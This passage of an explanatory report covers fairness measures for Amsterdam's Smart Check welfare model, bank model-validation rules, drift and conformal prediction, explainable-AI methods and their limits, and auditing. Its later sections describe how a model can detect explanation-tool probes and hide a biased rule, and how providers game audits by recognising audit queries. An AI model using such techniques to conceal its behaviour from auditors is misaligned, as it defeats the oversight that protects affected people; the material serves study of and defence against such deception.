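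| False positive rate | Of people who need no investigation, how many does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, how many need no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken.

The measures conflict because the groups differ in how many people carry the "investigation-worthy" label. The figures in the table imply about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others. An invented example with simpler numbers shows the effect. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 in A and 200 in B have made serious errors. A model finds 60% of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else:

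- In A it flags 60 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so 60% of its flags are mistakes.
- In B it flags 120 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so 40% of its flags are mistakes.

The false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but the false discovery rates are far apart. A developer could equalize them by flagging fewer innocent people in A than in B, but the false positive rates would then differ. A model that never flagged an innocent person would avoid this conflict, but if it found the same proportion of errors in each group, it would still flag twice as many people in B. The mathematics shows only that imperfect models can't satisfy all the measures at once when the groups' true rates differ. Some adjustments narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

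A developer therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on which harm matters most. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it mainly wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

### Smart Check on live applications

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators reviewed the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants, if anything, less often than Dutch ones.

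Amsterdam then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the retrained model had almost equal false positive shares for the two groups. However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse.

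From June to August 2023, the retrained model screened every incoming application, and its flags led to real investigations. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and was 22% more likely to flag a woman wrongly than a man. The city also investigated more people but found problems hardly more often than before. In late November, it announced that it would shelve the project.

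Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which is unsurprising in a model trained on data where over half the cases were worth investigating. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since a three-month pilot produces a limited number of wrongful flags in each group. Comparison was also difficult because Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the city had left a random share of applications with caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods over the same months.

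The analysis also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. When it reran parts of its own work, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data.

City officials had believed they could prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights, according to the article republished by the Pulitzer Center. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city cited its bias analysis as a reason to expect equal treatment, and said it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that a council of welfare recipients consulted by the city had sharply criticised the project. Political pressure to end it grew. Lighthouse Reports concludes that Amsterdam followed all the usual advice on responsible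 AI and still failed. That is a fair judgement of the model, but the testing helped the city stop within months of the pilot, whereas Australia went on using averaging for almost three years after the public outcry of 2016.

### Independent model validation

Banking offers an example of what a permanent system of checks might look like, which neither case shows. US supervisors have published guidance on checking credit scores since at least 1997. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued general guidance on models, known as SR 11-7. A third supervisor, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

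The new guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. To check conceptual soundness, a validator examines the design, assumptions and data. In the earlier example of the credit model with a mistyped weight, the validator would ask why eight years at one address should make an applicant riskier. In outcomes analysis, the validator compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default, roughly 100 of them should have defaulted. Monitoring repeats these checks as the bank's customers, products and markets change.

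The people who do this work need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The guidance calls this "effective challenge". Under the guidance, banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Banks should also validate the models they buy by comparing the outputs with real outcomes, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

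All of this is advice, and SR 26-2 states that failure to follow it won't bring supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the guidance defines "model" more narrowly than its predecessor did.

That definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank could easily exclude a formula like Robodebt's on these grounds, since it consists of a division and a subtraction. But the division relies on the false statistical assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. A bank that sorts its software by complexity may never have such an assumption checked.

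SR 26-2 also excludes AI agents and generative AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the supervisors planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. By October, all three supervisors were asking banks how they limit, monitor, audit and shut down agents, according to Reuters sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

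The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when it issued a framework for its examiners. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, performance monitoring and extensions to model risk management. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the harm it could do, not by its sophistication. It says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the invoice agent would need close supervision if a bank used it.

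But the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations. The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. In late 2026, therefore, a US bank can find official advice on validating an agent, but neither document requires it to do so.

### Measuring drift

A rule that was sound at approval can become unsound when the population changes, which statisticians call drift. Lenders often look for it with the population stability index (PSI). They divide cases into bands, for example by score, and compare the share in each band now (a) with the share at approval (e):

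PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose half the lender's applicants scored below 10% when the committee approved the credit model, and half scored above. A year later, 70% score below and 30% above:

PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

If nothing changes, the population stability index (PSI) is zero. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher indicates a major shift. The lender should therefore find out why its applicants look safer. It may have attracted better customers, or a data supplier may have stopped reporting some missed payments.

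A similar calculation would have given Amsterdam a warning before the pilot. Half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. A shift from 50/50 to 7/93 gives a PSI of about 1.1, more than four times the usual alarm level. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

The rule of thumb assumes large samples and fixed bands. Even if nothing has changed, random variation produces an average PSI of roughly

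(number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bands and 100 cases in each sample, this comes to 0.18, so a small lender would often investigate shifts that were pure chance. With 10,000 cases in each, it falls to about 0.002.

The lender also has to assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed before treating a low PSI as evidence that the model still works. In a recession, applicants might report the same debts and payment histories as before but default twice as often. The PSI would stay near zero while the model's predictions became badly wrong. The PSI also can't show that a rule was wrong from the start, so even Robodebt could have had a PSI of zero every year.

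### Referring uncertain cases to people

Drift measures describe the whole population, but the lender also needs to know which individual decisions to leave to the model. The lender can use conformal prediction for this with any model. It gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a single prediction, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true outcome.

The lender starts with, say, 99 past borrowers whose records it didn't use to train the model. For each, it calculates an error score, which is one minus the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the model assigned a borrower a 7% chance of default, his score is 0.07 if he repaid and 0.93 if he defaulted. The lender sorts the 99 scores and, for a 90% guarantee, takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85, as its limit.

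For a new applicant, the lender tries both outcomes and keeps each one whose error score would be 0.85 or less:

| Model's chance of default | Error score if she repays | Error score if she defaults | Outcomes kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.93 | Repay | Lend automatically |
| 31% | 0.31 | 0.69 | Repay, default | Refer to a credit officer |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | Default | Refuse automatically |

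If the new applicant is drawn from the same population as the 99 borrowers, her error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. With a poor model, the set includes both outcomes more often, which leaves more work for the credit officers.

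The guarantee covers all applications together, including the referred ones, so the error rate among automatic decisions can be higher than the overall limit. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications and refers 400. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so any errors must be among the 600 automatic decisions. The guarantee permits an average of 100 errors, or one in every six automatic decisions.

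It also allows those errors to fall on one kind of case. If 10% of borrowers default, a system that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90% of the time and misses every default. To address this, the lender can set separate limits for borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted, or for different groups of applicants. Each limit needs its own set of past cases. Applicants in groups for which the model predicts poorly will be referred more often and wait longer for an answer.

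The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does the lender's own policy, because the lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Its 99 past borrowers are all people it accepted, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the sort of applicant it has always refused. For the same reason, outcomes analysis can't show how many of the lender's refusals were mistakes.

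The direct remedy is to lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse, and see how many repay. The lender loses money on those who default. A welfare office has the same problem, since it rarely learns about errors in applications it never investigates. To measure them, it would have to investigate a random sample of people it has no reason to suspect.

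## What can an explanation of a decision establish?

Error rates and drift measures describe many decisions at once. A refused applicant wants to know about her own case, and other people need explanations for other purposes:

| Person | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The refused applicant | Why did the lender refuse me, and what would have to change? |
| Operator | The credit officer who handles her appeal | Should this refusal stand? |
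| Engineer | A developer of the credit model | What does the model rely on in general, and is any of it a mistake? |
| Investigator | An auditor looking into the refusal months later | What caused this outcome? |

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, matches common explainable AI (XAI) techniques to questions like these. Feature attribution answers "why?" by dividing the result among the inputs. Counterfactual explanations answer "how could the result have been different?", and example-based explanations show similar cases. The credit officer's question is the hardest, because knowing how a model reached a refusal doesn't settle whether the refusal was right.

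### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, relies on Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned. Suppose a score is 0 with neither of two features, 10 with feature A alone, 20 with B alone and 50 with both. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
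|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 − 0 = 10 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The method assigns 20 points to A and 30 to B, for a total score of 50. Their separate effects add up to only 30 points. The other 20 appear only when both features are present, and the method splits them equally.

Removing A from the full case lowers the score from 50 to 20, a drop of 30, and adding A to an empty case raises it by 10. A's Shapley value of 20 therefore doesn't give the effect of either change. If A is a quantity, such as debt, its Shapley value also doesn't show how the score would change if the debt were slightly smaller.

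*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates the mathematical justification for this average from the original SHAP paper of 2017. Among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. None of these conditions concerns what would happen if an applicant changed something.

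A real model can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a baseline, usually a set of past cases. For a linear formula such as the lender's z, each contribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. Here is the applicant with the 31% chance of default, compared with two invented baselines:

| Input | Applicant | Average borrower | Contribution to z | Average refused applicant | Contribution to z |
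|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | +0.6 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Debts as a fraction of income | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Years at address | 2 | 7 | +0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The applicant's missed payment counts against her in the first comparison and in her favour in the second, and both calculations are correct. If the lender cites the missed payment in a refusal letter, it should therefore say whom it compared her with.

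### Methods that disagree about the same decision

LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets. One of the models was a neural network that sorted criminal defendants into high and low risk using seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed much more closely in one of the image tests, where both scored whole regions of a picture and their rankings had a correlation of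 0.90.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations at work. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

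*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement is harmless because the methods compute different quantities and need not match. On this view, a method is unstable only if repeating it with the same settings gives different rankings. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a lender that has to state one main reason for a refusal. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

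Changing the model can change the explanation even when the decisions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that agree in their predictions but differ in their attributions. This can happen when features are correlated. If applicants' incomes and rents rise and fall together, one training run may put most of the weight on income and another on rent, with almost identical predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and put every feature in order. It proposes averaging the attributions of many models, which leaves correlated features roughly tied. The average describes the data fairly, but it may not describe the particular model that refused the applicant.

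### The impossibility theorem

A correctly computed attribution can still be useless for the applicant's most practical question, whether raising or lowering an input would help her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

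The problem is easiest to see with a single input, where completeness alone determines the attribution. Two imaginary credit models, for example, use only debts. Both give a 31% chance of default when debts are 40% of income, and both average 16% over past borrowers, so debts get an attribution of 15 percentage points in each. Around 40%, the chance of default rises with debt in the first model but falls in the second, where differences at other debt levels keep the average at 16%. Paying off a little debt would therefore help an applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, even though the attribution is the same.

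Bilodeau and colleagues showed how to build such a pair for any two behaviours near the applicant's values. They then treated the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is the chance of giving no alarm when the behaviour is absent, both measured for the model on which the test does worst. For any rule that uses only the attribution:

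specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 50% for each.

The theorem requires an input that can vary continuously around the applicant's value and a baseline that includes values outside the range in question. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but the lender's three-weight formula is not. With that formula, dividing an attribution by the applicant's distance from the baseline average gives the weight (0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 for missed payments).

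The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained models might behave better in practice. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.

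Two approaches remain. For very small changes, the gradient gives a reliable answer. For larger ones, an engineer can run the model again with different inputs and see what happens. Suppose that an input varies by up to s, that the engineer wants to detect an effect of size e, and that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. The chance of detecting the effect with n random runs is then at least

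1 − (1 − 2e / Ls)ⁿ

With s = 5%, e = 1% and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features would need about 20,000 runs. A small credit model could complete that many runs quickly, but the method is infeasible for all the pixels in a camera image.

### Counterfactual explanations

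A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. With the lender's cut-off at 20%, the applicant at 31% would have got her loan with any one of these changes:

- debts at 25% of her income instead of 40% (a 19.8% chance of default)
- no missed payments instead of one (16.8%)
- eight years at her address instead of two (19.8%)

The lender can check each statement by running the model once, however complicated it is. Choosing which one to send her is harder, because lenders would normally report the smallest change, and there is no obvious way to compare 15 percentage points of debt with six years at an address. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next, and that a counterfactual leaves out whatever isn't in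 the database.

A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. If the applicant moves to a cheaper flat and cuts her debts to 25% of income, her years at her address reset to zero, so the model predicts a 23% chance of default and the lender refuses her again. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

A counterfactual can make a faulty rule easy to spot. The woman whom the lender refused because of the mistyped weight had lived at the same address for eight years. Her counterfactual is that she would have got the loan if she had lived there for only four. A credit officer who read this would probably suspect a mistake.

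### Models that people can read

Rudin would prefer the lender to use a model that people can read. She argues that an explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model. The lender could use it instead if it matched the first perfectly, but an explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten.

An explanation can closely match a model's predictions but use different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in US data. A formula that includes race could therefore reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook such a formula for the model itself when it accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, of depending on race.

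Her main example of a readable alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1% of those factors, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

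A learning program called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, a rule is included only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can rule out large groups at once, and it found the best list in under a minute.

Three rules matched COMPAS, but this doesn't show that they would match a good neural network. COMPAS is a secret, questionnaire-based scoring system that experts designed, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if the company published it. Her broader claim is that complex models rarely do much better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records.

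Later measurements partly support Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score with a maximum of 1 that weights rare and common classes equally. XGBoost, the tree-building method, beat the better of logistic regression (the lender's kind of formula) and a single decision tree by less than 0.05 on five datasets, but by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate. Readable models can take more work to build, as Rudin admits. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, the methods that force a model to stay small took significantly longer to train.

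In reply to Rudin, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that explanations of black boxes are partly false, but compares them to scientific models, which help people understand despite leaving things out. It adds that a readable model also simplifies the world. This defence is reasonable when an engineer uses explanations to learn how a model generally behaves. It is much weaker for a refused applicant, who gains nothing from an explanation that is false in her case, even if it is true for most other people.

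Being able to read a model may not help people. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Amsterdam's Smart Check was also readable, but the city found the model's bias by comparing error rates across groups.

How much accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model depends on its own data, so general comparisons can't settle the choice. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task. A lender could do this voluntarily, and if the difference were one or two percentage points, it would struggle to justify the black box to the people it refuses.

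### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A credit officer reviewing an appeal will see the model's score and perhaps an explanation of it. Haag combined experiments from 27 articles in which people made yes-or-no judgements. People who had both the AI's prediction and an explanation were more accurate than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people who had only the prediction, but by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen participant with an explanation would score higher than one with only the prediction about 52.5% of the time.

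Even that may overstate the gain, which was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gain was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with wide margins of error for the last two.

These averages measure accuracy, which can rise while people catch fewer of the system's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 70 of its 80 correct answers and reject 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 80 cases right. With explanations, they trust the system more, accept 78 correct answers and reject only 4 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 82%, but people now miss 16 of the system's 20 errors instead of 10, which is a worse result for an appeal desk because its purpose is to find those errors.

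Studies that measured this kind of over-reliance directly have had mixed results. According to *Exploring the impact of explainable AI*, the evidence on whether attributions reduce it is inconclusive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that AI errors sometimes mislead people, especially when the explanations are too complex or don't make uncertainty clear. It also cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants notice when the AI was wrong. People were more likely to question the result when a picture and a text gave conflicting explanations, but when both explanations were wrong in the same direction, they could reinforce each other.

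Before a lender counts the explanations shown to its officers as a safeguard, it should plant known errors in the appeals queue and compare how many the officers catch with and without the explanations.

### Inside a language model

Attributions and counterfactuals mostly describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations in between, and it has had some success with language models on short, simple tasks.

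In 2025, Anthropic published results from applying a method called circuit tracing to its model Claude. The method breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how they influence one another and the output. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that in a rhyming poem, Claude internally selected the last word of a line before producing the words leading up to it. In an arithmetic example, Claude started with the final number and then produced steps to reach it, so its written working was a poor guide to the calculation.

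Anthropic cautioned that even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it showed might come from the tools rather than the model. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People also had to label the features by hand, which was slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes using language models for this step.

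Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. It measures the average effect of a model's internal activity on later output, across many contexts, to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control. The averaging is a drawback for an investigator, because activity that usually leads to one word may have had a different effect in a particular case. Most of the model's processing also lies outside the set of concepts that the lens picks out.

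*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes what such methods can and can't do. Researchers can identify a part of a model that retrieves a fact about Paris, for example, and confirm its role by interfering with it, but they often can't tell whether it is the only part that does so. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is much harder to analyse, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone can control it. An invoice agent may produce hundreds of tokens and several tool calls before it pays, so its behaviour is of this harder kind.

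If that agent pays a fraudster, an investigator will probably learn more from a counterfactual test. Suppose she runs the saved case 100 times with the original invoice and 100 times with one suspicious sentence removed, using dummy accounts. If the agent pays the fraudster 60 times in the first set and never in the second, the sentence almost certainly made the fraud possible, even though nobody knows what happened inside the model. She can run this test only if the firm has kept the same version of the model, the full text of the invoice and a copy of the agent's memory from that day.

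## How can an explanation mislead, by design or by accident?

If a firm wants to know what went wrong with its invoice agent, an investigator can rerun the agent and rely on the result. But a lender accused of discrimination may not want anyone to find out what happened, and it usually controls both the model and the software that explains it.

### How a model can fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial records, many of which couldn't describe a real person. LIME's random changes might give an applicant −0.4 missed payments, and SHAP might combine a 19-year-old's age with a baseline borrower's 30 years at one address.

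Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner can hide a model's bias from these tools, which test the model on altered copies of real records. Their model uses a detector to separate real records from artificial ones. It applies a biased rule to every record that the detector classes as real and a harmless rule to the rest, so the explanation tool mostly measures the harmless rule. To build the detector, the team altered real records as LIME or SHAP would, labelled the copies as artificial, and trained an ordinary classifier on the real records and the copies.

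They tried this on three public datasets, each with a biased rule that used a single sensitive feature. In the COMPAS data, for example, the rule labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The table gives the share of test cases in which a harmless feature displaced the sensitive one as the most important:

| Dataset | Hidden rule used only | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
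|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | White share of population | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 borrowers) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

Before the attack, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 for one defendant and every other feature zero. Afterward, it gave race zero and assigned 0.42 to a meaningless feature the researchers had added.

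The version built to fool LIME still made the same decision as the biased rule in every real test case. The version built to fool SHAP did so in 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of German Credit cases and 75% of Communities and Crime cases. The 100% in the table therefore overstates the attack's success. If the harmless rule agreed with the biased one half the time, the detector must have mistaken about half of the real communities for artificial ones. In that case, the model was actually less discriminatory, and SHAP's explanation was partly right. The attack on SHAP was also less successful when the harmless rule used two features instead of one, working in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

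No lender would use a rule this crude, but if a tool misses it, an auditor can't rely on that tool to find a subtler one. To deceive the auditor, the model's owner needs to know which tool the auditor will use, because the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

### Defences and later tests

The obvious defence is to make the artificial records more realistic. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes several ways to do this, such as drawing the records from close to the case being explained, letting the user forbid impossible combinations of values, or training a program to generate plausible data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) instead compares each artificial record with real ones that received the same decision, and removes the most abnormal before computing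 the explanation. This method can also reveal that a model is hiding something, and an auditor needs only query access to the model to use it.

An owner who knows about a defence can retrain the detector on the improved records, much as attackers adapted to the filters against prompt injection. The attack fails only if the detector can no longer tell those records from real ones. To make records that realistic, an auditor needs good data about real applicants, which often only the lender has.

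Two studies repeated the attack in 2025. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) obtained nearly identical results on COMPAS. They then multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP values together. As the detector improved, the product kept identifying race for longer than either method alone. They tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP, so we don't know how well it would work against one built for the combination.

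Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried six attacks on models that detect phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. The attack from 2020 worked on all four datasets and all four types of model. Three other attacks that hide a sensitive feature also worked on all four datasets. One of these changes only the baseline cases that SHAP uses, not the model, but it had little effect on the sensitive feature's importance in two of the four versions of SHAP tested. Two attacks that alter a single input to produce a chosen explanation barely worked, but Mia and Pritom had to write their own version of one because its code was unpublished. They knew of reliable defences against only two of the six attacks.

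### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender can also mislead an applicant without changing the model or stating anything false. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou took one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset and ran ten programs that search for changes that would have reversed the refusal. Nine found one. One result required only a bank account, another required only some other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex. All nine were correct, so a lender choosing among them could include or leave out almost any feature.

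Some explanation programs make it easy to mislead. DiCE, a popular one, lets the user list the features that may appear in its explanations, so a lender can keep sex and age out by leaving them off the list. Other methods, including LIME, use random sampling and can give a different explanation on each run. Suppose a method gives an applicant's nationality as the main reason in 90% of runs. A lender that runs it 30 times has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of getting at least one explanation with a different main reason, and it can send the applicant that one.

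*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to prevent this. The lender commits in advance to the model's weights and the settings of the explanation method. For each case, the lender then proves that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. LIME's random numbers depend on one value from the lender and another from the applicant, so the lender can't rerun the method until it likes the result. For a very small neural network (two layers of 16 units), the proof took about 70 seconds to produce and 0.11 seconds to check.

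Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop an owner who trains the model itself to make biased decisions and produce harmless-looking explanations. A single network trained to imitate the three-part model from 2020 would pass their check, because LIME's output would be computed correctly from a model trained to mislead.

### What access an auditor needs

Explanations from a remote service are weak evidence of its honesty. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for one reason and gives them another. They prove that a single explanation can't expose the lie, because the service can always construct a reason that fits the case. Comparing several explanations might reveal a contradiction, but the chance of finding one is low in practical settings.

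An auditor can instead ignore the explanations and measure the decisions, for example by comparing approval rates for two groups. This fails if the system's owner knows which cases are part of the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta learned which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found instead of filtering scams systematically.

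Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a provider has to falsify. In an audit of 400 cases, 200 from each group, the smallest number of changes that hides an excess gap of one percentage point is

0.01 × 200 = 2

The auditor may know the true decisions for a few of the cases, perhaps because real customers shared them. If there are five such cases, and the provider fails to recognise each with probability 0.8, the chance of catching either of the two changes is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵, or about 2%.

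Under their remedy, the provider must answer 2,000 cases and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which ones it took, so the provider has to make all 2,000 look fair. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, changing 220 answers would let the provider pass with 95% probability and give the auditor a 37% chance of noticing. But the formula gives a number that is certainly enough, and the provider could pass with fewer changes. If about half of each group is approved, a normal approximation gives roughly 84 changes and a 16% chance of detection, which is still eight times the original 2%.

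A provider could also answer the entire audit with a fairer model. To detect this, the auditor needs decisions from a source the provider can't identify, such as letters that real applicants received. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) develops this idea and allows the second source to differ somewhat from the provider's answers.

| What the auditor has | What a dishonest owner can still do |
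|---|---|
| One explanation | Invent a reason that fits the case |
| Answers to queries that the owner recognises | Answer them with a different model |
| Proof that the explanation tool ran correctly | Train the model to give harmless explanations |
| Answers to cases hidden among many others | Use a different model for the whole audit |
| Hidden cases and decisions collected from applicants | Discriminate too slightly, or against too small a group, for the sample to show |
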